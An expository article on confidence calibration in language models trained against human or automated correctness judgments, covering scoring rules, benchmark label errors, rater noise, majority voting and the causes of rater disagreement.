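# What calibration means when the training labels are human judgments of correctness

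## What is calibration, and what is it measured against?

Calibration is a property of probability forecasts. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days for which she gives an 80% chance of rain, on about 30% of the days for which she gives 30%, and so on. The definition compares each stated probability with how often it rained over all the days given that probability, so it does not apply to a single day.

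Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can make forecasts of this kind about their own answers. A user asks a question, and the model gives an answer and adds "Confidence: 80%". The number has practical uses. A hospital might let staff act on answers above 95% and send the rest to a specialist, which is sensible only if answers above 95% are nearly always right. A model's *confidence* in an answer is the probability, between 0 and 1, that it gives for the answer being correct, and the model is calibrated if, for every value c that it uses,

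Pr(correct | confidence = c) = c.

### Confidence bins and expected calibration error

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and uses only three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.70 | 300 | 180 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 500 | 420 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

This model is calibrated at 0.50 and overconfident at the two higher levels. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, with each gap weighted by the share of answers in its row. For this model, the ECE is 0.2 × 0.00 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.06.

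Real models use more than three confidence values, so researchers sort answers into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share correct. Binning can hide errors. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at confidence 0.72, of which 62 are right, and 100 at 0.78, of which 88 are right. Both groups are off by 0.10, in opposite directions. In a bin that runs from 0.7 to 0.8, the average confidence and the share correct are both 0.75, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE.

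A model can also have a low ECE when its confidence doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Of the 1,000 answers in the table, 700 are correct. A model that assigned 0.70 to every answer would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check. Researchers therefore usually report a measure of discrimination alongside the ECE. A common choice is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly picked correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked incorrect one, with ties counting half. A model that always assigns the base rate as its confidence has an AUROC of 0.5.

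### Proper scoring rules

ECE is a way of checking forecasts after the fact. To get calibrated forecasts in the first place one needs a penalty that makes honesty the forecaster's best policy. A *proper scoring rule* is such a penalty: its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability of the recorded outcome. The best-known example is the squared error, or Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. Let X be the recorded outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, and let p be the probability that X = 1. A forecaster who reports c can expect a penalty of

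E[(c − X)²] = p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²
= (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the report, and (c − p)² has its minimum, zero, when c = p.

Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. With the absolute error |c − X| and p = 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.7 − 0.4c, so the forecaster does best by reporting 1.0 instead of 0.7. The logarithmic score is −log c if the event happens and −log(1 − c) if it doesn't. It is proper, like the Brier score, but it grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero.

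Unlike ECE, the Brier score also reflects how well a model separates answers that are likely to be correct from those that aren't. The model in the table has a Brier score of 0.194. The model that gives every answer 0.70 is better calibrated but scores worse, at 0.210, because it doesn't separate them at all. If the first model kept its three groups but changed their probabilities to 0.50, 0.60 and 0.84, it would be calibrated too, and its score would improve to about 0.189.

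An answer that has already been written is either right or wrong, so "the true probability" that it is correct is relative to the limited information the model has about it. It is how often answers are correct among those the model can't distinguish from this one.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, a program compares it with a reference answer and pays a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and training then makes well-rewarded outputs more likely. A lucky guess earns as much as a solid derivation under this scheme, and nothing is lost by sounding sure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the Brier score to the reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence c, and receives

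R = X − (c − X)²,

where X is 1 if the answer matches the reference. It might seem that the second term would tempt the model to give answers it knows to be wrong, with confidence zero, and so collect a perfect calibration score. The proof above shows why it doesn't. If an answer has probability p of matching, its expected reward is

p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)².

For any given answer, the best confidence to report is c = p, which makes the answer worth p². An answer with a 60% chance of being correct is then worth 0.36 and one with a 40% chance is worth 0.16, so the model should give the likelier answer and report its chance honestly. This result depends on the scoring rule. If the logarithmic score replaces the squared error, an answer with a 50% chance, honestly reported, is worth 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a surely wrong answer at confidence zero is worth 0, so the model can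 again score higher by giving a wrong answer. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded proper scoring rules, suitably scaled, avoid this problem.

They tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They deleted some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. Training on matches alone gave 63.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.37, while the combined reward gave 62.1% and 0.03. Prompting the conventionally trained model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its ECE only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. The improvement carried over partly to six datasets that the model had not trained on, where the ECE was 0.21, against 0.46 with the conventional reward.

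Later work has kept the squared error but changed other parts of the method. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is the same reward multiplied out. In its tests, the ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 while accuracy rose slightly, from 0.345 to 0.358. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) doesn't use reinforcement learning. It computes the squared error for every numeral from 0 to 100 that the model might write, weights each error by the model's probability of writing that numeral, and adjusts the model to reduce the total. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained in this general way still write only a handful of distinct values, so right and wrong answers often get the same confidence. It instead reads the confidence from the relative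 probability of two reserved vocabulary items, which varies continuously.

### Truth and judgment

All of this work describes X as correctness, but the training program records something narrower. In the HotpotQA experiment, X was 1 when the model's answer matched the stored answer character for character. The program therefore counted a right answer as wrong if it was worded differently, and accepted a wrong answer if the person who wrote the stored answer had made the same mistake.

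Calibration can be defined against either of two variables. The *truth*, Y, is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. It is latent, meaning that nobody observes it directly. The *judgment*, A, is 1 if a rater accepts the answer as correct and 0 if the rater rejects it. A rater is whatever makes this judgment, such as a person, a committee, or a program with an answer key. A model is *calibrated to truth* if, among answers given confidence c, a share c is correct. It is *calibrated to judgments* if raters accept a share c of those answers.

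The Brier proof holds for whichever variable takes the place of X. If that variable is Y, the best report is the probability that the answer is correct. Training programs have A, not Y, so the best report in training is the probability that the rater will accept the answer. The proof gives no reason to expect the model to report anything about Y except to the extent that A depends on Y.

Two numbers describe that dependence in the simplest case:

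a = Pr(A = 1 | Y = 0), the chance that a rater accepts an incorrect answer,
b = Pr(A = 1 | Y = 1), the chance that a rater accepts a correct one.

A perfect rater has a = 0 and b = 1. If a and b are equal, the rater accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so the verdicts carry no information about which answers are right. Most raters fall somewhere between. If a rater with a = 0.2 and b = 0.9 marks the 1,000 answers from the table, 700 correct and 300 incorrect, the rater will on average reject 70 of the correct answers and accept 60 of the incorrect ones, making 130 labels wrong. Given a and b, one can calculate how far calibration to judgments departs from calibration to truth. But a and b depend on both the rater and the set of answers, so they may change when the answers do, for example if training makes a model's mistakes more persuasive.

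### Where correctness labels come from

Labels from an answer key depend on human judgment even when a program compares the model's answer with the stored one, because a person wrote both the key and the rule for what counts as a match. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from PHYBench, a set of physics problems. A model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the key had (√6/18)P. The two expressions are equal, but the scoring program gave the answer zero.

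Many tasks have no short answer to check against, so experts have to read the work. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes mathematicians who met at Harvard for two days to grade proofs written by AI systems. They passed a proof if its flaws were minor and looked easy to fix, as a journal does when it accepts a paper with minor revisions. Some proofs were so close to this standard that the final scores were slightly uncertain.

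Expert time is expensive, so for everyday questions companies turn to crowd raters, who are hired in large numbers and not for expertise. How a company rewards the work can shape the labels. Human raters wrote the questions and answers for SimpleQA, OpenAI's 2024 test of 4,326 short factual questions. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) counted 119 questions in the test about the founding dates of municipalities in Colombia, which they attribute to misaligned incentives. Presumably a rater who has written one such question can write the next very quickly.

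Language models increasingly take the place of human raters. In the project behind *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), contributors wrote questions and answers, and only the model judges marking other models' replies had access to those answers. Such judges grade inconsistently on borderline cases. Haas and colleagues had one grade each reply ten times and looked at the replies on which its grades disagreed most. In one, a model wrote that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 180 stars an hour, while the answer key gave 200. Developers usually validate a model judge by comparing it with people. In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims made in peer reviews, automatic labels matched the human consensus on 271 of 300 claims. This agreement is good, but it would be just as good if the people were wrong about some of the claims and the automatic labels repeated their mistakes.

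### How often the labels are wrong

Humanity's Last Exam has the most heavily audited answer key. It is a set of 2,500 questions from many academic fields, written by experts to test the limits of language models. In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for scientific research, used human reviewers and AI analysis to check the chemistry and biology questions against the published literature. It judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer in full. The exam creators' own paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), gives lower figures. It puts expert disagreement at 15.4% for the whole exam and about 18% for biology, chemistry and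 health, or 25% if a single dissenting expert counts. These are not quite error rates, because an expert who disagrees with the key may be the one who is wrong.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 items. Outside specialists judged each question and answer, several language models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts weighed the results. Only 668 items passed unchanged. Two expert teams independently proposed repairs for the flawed items, 1,143 of which were revised, and another 689 items remained uncertain. The three quarters that did not pass unchanged do not all have wrong answers, because some repairs changed only the written explanation, which is not scored, and "uncertain" often means that nobody on hand could settle the matter. Among the items that failed the initial check, the reviewers found 36.8% of the mathematics answers and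 38.2% of the biology and medicine answers invalid, which is a better guide to how much of the key is wrong.

One repaired item concerns speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a large one accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the pieces are accepted when the same model does both jobs. In theory the rate is exactly 1, but the key had "less than 1", on the ground that computer hardware introduces small rounding differences. A model lost the point for answering correctly and would have gained it for answering "less than 1". A wrong key therefore both lowers b and raises a.

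For SimpleQA, Haas and colleagues looked for conflicting sources using search-equipped models and the web pages the raters had cited. From a pool of 1,218 questions, they removed 101 that were ambiguous or had sources pointing to different answers, then 44 more whose numerical answers no source supported to within 5%. These removals make up 12% of the pool, which probably overestimates the share of such questions in SimpleQA as a whole, because they had built the pool by favoring questions that leading models got wrong, and models are very likely to be marked wrong on a question with a wrong answer key. However, the 12% doesn't include questions they kept after correcting faulty answers.

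Selection matters even more in the physics audit. Ansari and colleagues had faculty members and graduate researchers review problems from six benchmarks, each in the reviewer's own subfield. They traced 194 of 308 apparent model errors to a defective question or reference answer, 95 to the grading program, and only 19 to the model itself. On four of the six benchmarks, however, the reviewers looked only at questions on which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. Checking rejected answers can reveal correct ones, which is evidence that b is below 1, but it can't reveal incorrect answers that the grader accepted, so the audit provides no evidence about a on those four benchmarks. The reviewers avoided this problem on the CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, by checking all 50 questions regardless of how the model had done. They found 30 defective, many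 because they lacked an assumption needed to determine a single answer.

Mathematics benchmarks contain errors too. FrontierMath, maintained by the research organization Epoch AI, is a collection of several hundred hard problems with answers that a program can check. They range from undergraduate level to a small top tier at research level. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) listed 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, 42% of the original set. Scores rose for every model, but according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) the ranking of the models stayed much the same. A stable ranking is enough for finding the best model, but calibration depends on how often answers are correct in absolute terms.

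Repairing an exam can greatly change a model's measured calibration. Zhai and colleagues tested the same models on the original and repaired exams, using a calibration error that runs from 0 to 100 and is closely related to ECE. On items whose question or answer they had changed, the error of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 63 to 28 as its accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. Over the full text-only exam, its calibration error fell from 45 to 36. Part of the drop may come from clearer questions, and because models helped with the audit, the repaired key may slightly favor answers that models tend to give. Still, a good part of what looked like overconfidence was confidence in answers that the old key wrongly rejected.

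If developers had trained GPT-5.2's confidence on the old key with a proper scoring rule, they would have penalized it for being sure of those answers. A model trained this way can lower the penalty by learning where the key is wrong, or it can keep estimating whether its answers are correct and accept some loss. Its confidence would track A in the first case and Y in the second, and the two differ on enough answers for the choice to matter.

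## What does a model trained on human judgments become calibrated to?

As the previous section showed, a model scored against raters' verdicts with a proper scoring rule does best by reporting the probability that raters will accept an answer. The gap between that probability and the probability that the answer is correct depends on the raters' errors. For the simplest kind of error, the two probabilities are linearly related.

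Let x be everything the model can use about a question and its answer. Let p = Pr(Y = 1 | x) be the chance that an answer with features x is correct, and q = Pr(A = 1 | x) the chance that a rater accepts it. A model with unlimited data and enough flexibility to fit any pattern in them learns to report q for every answer, so it is calibrated to the raters' judgments. Reporting p instead would raise its expected squared error against the raters' labels by (p − q)², so training favors q over the true chance of correctness wherever the two differ.

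The logarithmic score also rewards reporting q, but it penalizes reporting the true probability of correctness more heavily than squared error does when that probability is near 0 or 1. Suppose an answer has a 99% chance of being correct and an 89.3% chance of being accepted. Reporting 0.99 instead of 0.893 raises the expected squared error only from 0.096 to 0.105, but it raises the expected logarithmic penalty from 0.34 to 0.50. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) analyzes a toy model of this problem in which some outcomes are mislabeled. A few mislabeled questions can dominate the logarithmic score of a forecaster who is rightly near certain, and the forecaster can improve the score by keeping all reports away from 0 and 1.

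### The acceptance formula

A rater can accept an answer because it is correct and the rater recognizes this, or because it is incorrect and the rater misses the mistake. Adding the two probabilities gives

Pr(A = 1 | x) = Pr(Y = 1 | x) · Pr(A = 1 | Y = 1, x) + Pr(Y = 0 | x) · Pr(A = 1 | Y = 0, x).

Now suppose that the raters make *class-conditional errors*, meaning that their error rates depend only on whether the answer is correct. A long answer and a short one, or an easy question and a hard one, then make no difference once the truth is fixed. The two acceptance probabilities on the right become the constants b and a, and the equation reduces to

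q = bp + a(1 − p) = a + (b − a)p.

For the rater from the previous section, who accepts 20% of incorrect answers and 90% of correct ones, q = 0.2 + 0.7p.

| Chance correct (p) | Chance accepted (q) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00 | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.27 | +0.17 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | −0.07 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

The raters' errors compress the model's confidence from the full 0-to-1 scale into the range from 0.2 to 0.9. Its confidence matches the true probability p that an answer is correct only at p = 2/3, and is too high below that point and too low above it. Even a model that could tell right answers from wrong ones with certainty would do best in training by reporting 0.9 for right answers and 0.2 for wrong ones.

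The two scales cross at a/(a + 1 − b), so the crossing point depends on the kind of mistake that raters make. A lenient rater who never rejects a correct answer has b = 1, which puts the crossing point at 1, so the model becomes overconfident about every answer that isn't certain to be correct. A strict rater who never accepts an incorrect answer has a = 0, and the model becomes underconfident about every answer that has any chance of being correct. A program that accepts only exact matches with a sound answer key is close to the strict case.

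### Rankings and cut-offs

As long as b is larger than a, an answer that is more likely to be correct is also more likely to be accepted. The model's confidence therefore still ranks the answers correctly, and someone who wants to check the least reliable tenth would pick the same answers whether they ranked them by chance of acceptance or by chance of being correct. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) prove in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* that the ranking with the best AUROC on the corrupted labels also has the best AUROC on the true labels, so a developer can find it without knowing a or b.

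Measuring AUROC against the rater's verdicts instead of the truth shrinks its distance from 0.5 by a constant factor, which is about 0.69 for the previous section's 1,000 answers, 700 of them correct. The model that sorted those answers into three levels of confidence has an AUROC of 0.68 against the truth and 0.62 against the verdicts. Its ranking of the answers is the same in both cases, and the lower score comes from the rater's errors.

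Cut-offs need more care because they refer to particular values. An answer with confidence 0.5 on the judgment scale satisfies 0.5 = 0.2 + 0.7p, so its chance of being correct is only 0.43. Someone who acts on every answer above 0.5 will therefore act on some that are more likely wrong than right. To pick out the answers with p above 0.5, the cut-off on the judgment scale has to be (a + b)/2, here 0.55. The effect is larger at the top of the scale. The hospital that lets staff act on answers above 95% and sends the rest to a specialist would send the specialist every answer, because none gets a confidence above 0.90. It could restore its policy by lowering the cut-off to 0.865, but it would have to know a and b. A later section ("What can be learned from one judgment per answer?") covers whether the labels can supply these numbers.

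The ranking is reliable only while rater errors are class-conditional, meaning that they depend only on whether the answer is correct. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being correct and, at the usual rater error rates, a 62% chance of being accepted. Another has only a 50% chance of being correct, but it is so fluent that raters would accept it 95% of the time if it were right and 60% of the time if it were wrong. Its chance of being accepted is 77.5%. A model trained perfectly on these verdicts will rank the second answer higher, even though it is less likely to be correct.

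*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) studies such answer-dependent errors and finds conditions under which the order is still preserved. One is that both error rates peak for answers with p near 0.5 and fall toward either end, as expected if raters mostly make mistakes on borderline cases. Another is that the rate of wrongful rejection minus the rate of wrongful acceptance must not grow as p rises. Raters who are misled by fluent mistakes may not meet either condition.

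A cut-off of 0.5 can still work even when q and p rank answers differently. If raters misjudge right and wrong versions of an answer equally often, at some rate f below one half, then q is above 0.5 exactly when p is, even if f varies from answer to answer. Any other cut-off depends on f. A 95% chance of being correct corresponds to a confidence of 0.86 if f is 0.1 and 0.68 if f is 0.3, so when f varies, no single cut-off on q can pick out the answers with at least a 95% chance of being correct.

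### When the two kinds of calibration coincide

The exact condition needs no assumption about the errors. Among the answers given confidence c, the accepted ones and the correct ones overlap in those that are both. Removing the overlap from each leaves

Pr(A = 1 | c) − Pr(Y = 1 | c) = Pr(A = 1, Y = 0 | c) − Pr(A = 0, Y = 1 | c).

A model calibrated to human judgments is also calibrated to truth if and only if, at every confidence level it uses, the number of wrong answers raters accept equals the number of right answers they reject.

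A rater's errors can nearly cancel over all the answers and still bias a model's confidence within groups of answers. The usual rater accepts 60 of the 300 wrong answers and rejects 70 of the 700 right ones, so the overall acceptance rate is 69%, close to the 70% that are correct. A developer who compared only these totals would miss the bias within groups. In the group of 200 answers of which half are correct, the rater accepts 20 wrong answers and rejects 10 right ones. In the group of 500 with 420 correct, the rater accepts 16 wrong answers and rejects 42 right ones. A model trained on these verdicts would give answers in the first group a confidence of 0.55, although the fraction correct is 0.50, and answers in the second a confidence of 0.79, although the fraction correct is 0.84.

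With class-conditional errors, balance at every confidence level is possible only if the raters make no mistakes or the model gives every answer the same confidence, a/(a + 1 − b). With the usual rater, the second case is an uninformative model that assigns every answer a confidence of 0.67 and is right two thirds of the time.

With answer-dependent errors, a model can be calibrated to truth even if its raters are often wrong. Suppose that raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones within any group, but know roughly how reliable each group is. In a group with 80% correct answers they accept 80% at random, and in a group with 40% correct they accept 40%. Out of 100 answers in the better group, they will on average accept 16 wrong ones and reject 16 right ones. Nearly a third of their verdicts in that group are mistaken, yet a model trained on their verdicts would be perfectly calibrated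 to truth. Calibration to truth requires the raters' errors to cancel at each level of confidence, and there is usually no reason why they should.

### An experiment with deliberately wrong labels

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) controlled the label errors themselves. Their model, Laya, reads a message and a question with a fixed list of options, such as which department should handle a complaint, and returns a probability for each option. They trained it on 2,818 examples written and labeled by a language model, then repeated the training after replacing some of the labels with wrong ones. In three runs, they picked the wrong option at random. In a fourth, they replaced each label they changed with the option that the cleanly trained model most often confused with it. They tested every version on the same 1,065 examples, whose labels they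 did not change.

| Wrong labels in training | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.9% | 93.5% | +6.6 points | 7.0% |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | 82.1% | −4.6 points | 6.4% |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | 71.2% | −12.3 points | 13.1% |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | 53.8% | −24.3 points | 24.4% |
| 20%, confusable | 79.4% | 72.2% | −7.2 points | 8.9% |

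The labels here are choices of an option, not judgments that an answer is right or wrong, but the same reasoning applies. If 10% of labels are wrong, the confidence that scores best in training for an option that is certainly right is 0.9. As a crude prediction, mean confidence should fall in proportion to the share of labels left intact, from 93.5% to about 84%, 75% and 56% in the three random runs. The observed values are 82%, 71% and 54%, so the acceptance formula accounts for most of the fall.

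At 10% noise, the model went from overconfident to underconfident, yet accuracy fell by only 0.2 points and ECE improved slightly, from 7.0% to 6.4%. ECE averages the size of the gaps between confidence and accuracy and ignores their direction, so it can be nearly the same before and after such a change. ECE was also misleadingly low with confusable labels. They lowered accuracy more than random labels did at the same rate, which brought accuracy closer to the model's lowered confidence and made ECE smaller.

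Whether a model appears calibrated depends as much on the test labels as on the training labels. If Khan and Misri had also corrupted 40% of the test labels, the model's top choice would have matched between 47% and 56% of them, depending on how many options the questions had. The model's mean confidence was 54%. A developer who drew training and test labels from the same faulty source could therefore have judged the model's average confidence to be about right when it was actually 24 points too low.

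Each noisy result comes from a single training run, and randomly replaced labels are a much simpler kind of error than human mistakes. After the main training, the program also uses a held-back part of the training data to rescale the model's probabilities, and that part contained wrong labels too. Training and rescaling both push confidence toward the frequencies in the corrupted labels, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

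### Why more labels of the same kind do not help

More data reduces the random error in an estimate but not the rater's systematic error. Suppose the usual rater judges 100 answers that each have a 90% chance of being correct. The share accepted will usually fall between 0.76 and 0.90, so it may by luck be close to the true value of 0.90. With 10,000 such answers, it will usually fall between 0.82 and 0.84. The larger sample gives a precise estimate of the rater's acceptance rate, 0.83, which is lower than the answers' actual chance of being correct.

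Training on the share of several raters who accept each answer has the same limitation. If three raters have the same a and b, each accepts with probability q, so the expected share is also q. If their error rates differ, the target is a straight line with the average a and the average b. Averaging makes each label less noisy but does not change its expected value.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove the corresponding result for the logarithmic score, that training on one randomly drawn rater's label has the same expected objective as training on the full distribution of votes. They tested this on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 photographs, each sorted into one of ten categories by about 50 people. An image classifier trained on one vote per image, redrawn on each pass through the data, had an ECE of 0.019, the same as one trained on the vote shares. Tao,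 Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, found that one annotation per example also worked as well as the full distribution for adjusting the confidence of already trained models, on all four of their benchmarks.

The equivalence describes what the model should learn, but a finite training run can still go wrong. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh reused each drawn vote for 50 passes before drawing another, the loss against the full distribution of votes rose from 0.50 to 0.67, presumably because the classifier had time to memorize individual votes. More votes or images would help, since the problem comes from too little data, but they would not change q.

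### Majority votes

A majority vote does change the target. Suppose that three raters each err 20% of the time on right and wrong answers alike, and that their errors are *conditionally independent*: once the truth is fixed, one rater's verdict says nothing about another's. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them err or if all three do, which happens with probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104.

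The vote cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. Five raters would bring it to 5.8% and eleven to 1.2%. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.9, a majority of three raters accepts 10.4% of wrong answers and 97.2% of right ones, so a model trained on the majority's decisions should report 0.104 + 0.868p.

| Chance correct | One rater, or the average of three | Majority of three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
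| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

The majority column is closer to the truth in every row, and with enough raters it would match the truth. This depends on two conditions. First, each rater must accept fewer than half of the wrong answers and more than half of the right ones. If a kind of mistake fools 60% of raters, a majority of three will accept it 65% of the time. Second, the raters' errors must be independent. If raters tend to make the same mistakes, the majority can be wrong however many raters there are (see "What if raters share the same mistakes?").

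Voting also discards the size of the majority. Tao and colleagues show the effect in a small simulation in which one group of examples splits the annotators 70 to 30. The majority label for that group is always the same, so training on majority labels pushes a model toward certainty about it. They then applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a model's raw scores by a constant chosen to fit held-out labels. This lowered the ECE from 3.3% to 1.1% when measured against majority labels, but raised it from 6.3% to 9.6% when measured against labels drawn from individual annotators. They call these individual draws "true labels", but both sets of labels are judgments.

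### How voting inflates confidence

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2026) works out how this effect grows with the number of people who vote. In the paper's model, a list of numbers describes each example, and weights shared by all labelers turn the list into a score s. Each of m labelers then independently gives the positive label with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). At a score of zero, either label is equally likely, and at scores far from zero, the labelers nearly all agree. The relative sizes of the weights determine how the examples rank, while their overall scale determines how close the probabilities come to 0 and 1.

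Logistic regression, which fits this kind of curve, recovers both the ranking and the scale when trained on all the individual labels. When trained on only the majority label for each example, it still recovers the ranking, but the scale is too large by a factor that grows like √m, where m is the number of labelers per example, because a majority vote amplifies small leanings. Suppose each labeler has a 60% chance of giving the positive label, which corresponds to a score of 0.41. The majority of 25 such labelers will be positive 85% of the time, which corresponds to a score of 1.70, about four times as large. The regression fits the majority's behavior, so its confidence describes how a panel of 25 would vote and is far too extreme for any one member. This inflation can't be undone from the majority labels alone, because many different scales fit them equally well unless we know how many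 people voted and how their probabilities depend on the score.

Individual labels also produce a better ranking when the assumed curve is right. The variance of the estimated direction of the weights falls in proportion to 1/m with all labels, but only to 1/√m with majority labels. When many labelers vote, the outcome is nearly certain for most examples, so only examples close to an even split still carry much information about the weights. If the assumed curve is wrong, majority labels can do better, because the variance with all labels stops falling as m grows, while the variance with majority labels keeps falling at the slower rate. Cheng and colleagues take this as a reason to clean data by voting when nobody can model the labelers' uncertainty properly.

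They use "calibrated" to mean that the model's probabilities match those of the labelers. In the notation used here, their target is Pr(A = 1 | x), and the inflation is a departure from that target, not necessarily from the truth. Suppose the correct label is the one that the shared score favors. Then the score determines the correct label, and a model calibrated to the truth would report 0 or 1. In the example with 25 labelers, the model that matches individual labelers assigns 0.60 to a label that is certainly correct, while the supposedly inflated model assigns 0.85, which is closer to the truth. Matching the labelers is the right goal if their disagreement reflects real uncertainty about the answer, but a poor one if it reflects only their mistakes.

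Their experiments on real data use the same standard. One used 108 photographs of two similar blue birds, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, each with 39 labels from crowd workers. As the number of labelers rose, models trained on all labels became clearly better at classification and calibration than models trained on majority labels. But the calibration error was the distance, on a log-odds scale, between the model's probability for a species and the share of labelers who chose it, and the classification error was the share of labelers who disagreed with the model's choice. If most workers mistook a bunting for a grosbeak, a model that repeated their mistake would score well on both.

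On the CIFAR-10H photographs, labelers were unanimous about more than 80% of the images, so voting changed little, and training on all labels performed about as well as training on the majority vote. Cheng and colleagues therefore selected 441 images on which at most 90% of labelers agreed, and the models trained on all labels again did better than those trained on the majority vote. For a third experiment, they built artificial labelers from a neural network so that the correct label for each image was known. Training on all labels produced fewer errors than majority voting and than two methods that estimate how reliable each labeler is. The experiment measured only how often the models chose the right category, not whether their confidence was calibrated.

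## Is disagreement between raters a sign of error, or of a question without one right answer?

Whether a model should match its raters depends on why they disagree. Suppose seven out of ten raters accept an answer and three reject it. The three may have clicked the wrong button, lacked a fact that the others knew, read the question differently, or had different tastes. In the first two cases, the answer is either right or wrong, and the model's confidence can track which. In the other two, it's less clear that there is a single right answer for the model's confidence to track.

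### Four reasons for a split

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates careless error with the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is. A rater marks it true on one occasion and false on another, when tired or distracted. The claim is true whichever label the rater chooses, so the truth Y exists and confidence should track it.

Their example of missing knowledge is the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. A rater with medical expertise marks it true both times, and a rater without that expertise marks it false both times. This claim is also either true or false, but asking the second rater again won't reveal which.

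Raters can disagree because a question is ambiguous. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of raters who mark each name in a text as a place or an organization. In a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", the city's name stands for a government, and raters will split if their instructions don't cover this usage. Neither label is correct until someone sets a rule. Sometimes a better rule doesn't help, because the text lacks the necessary information. A post that contains a slur may be hateful, or its author may belong to the group the slur targets and be reclaiming the word. The post has a particular author, so there is a right answer, but a rater who sees only the text can at best give a probability. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which draws on interviews and earlier literature, separates the two problems because the first calls for clearer instructions and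 the second for better data.

*Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) examines tweets that often involve matters of taste or value. Five crowd workers had labeled each tweet as offensive or not. One reads "U r going to jail", and whether it offends depends on how sensitive the reader is to threats. No further fact about the tweet would settle the question. A model can be calibrated to the share of a given population that takes offense, but that share is a fact about the people rather than the tweet.

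### The same split from different causes

Each of these causes can produce a split of exactly 70 to 30, as the following table shows for a large number of raters.

| What the raters do | Is the majority's answer correct? |
| --- | --- |
| All know the answer, but each clicks at random 60% of the time | Yes |
| 40% know the answer and the rest guess | Yes |
| 70% share a misconception | No |
| 70% read the question one way and 30% the other | Depends on the intended reading |
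| 70% take offense and 30% don't | No truth beyond the split |

In the first two rows, 40% of the verdicts are based on knowledge and half of the remaining 60% are right by luck, so 70% are right in total. Someone who sees only the totals can't tell which row they came from.

In real data, too, the size of the split reveals little about the cause of the disagreement. A linguist working with Sandri and colleagues recorded the most probable cause for 2,574 tweets on which the five workers had disagreed. Subjectivity accounted for 66% of the 3–2 splits and 67% of the 4–1 splits, ambiguity for 20% and 19%, and missing context for 14% and 13%. Carelessness explained only 12 tweets, probably because the dataset's creators had screened out unreliable workers. These causes are also judgments. A second linguist agreed with the first only moderately on a sample of 200, and about 40% of the tweets seemed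 to have more than one cause.

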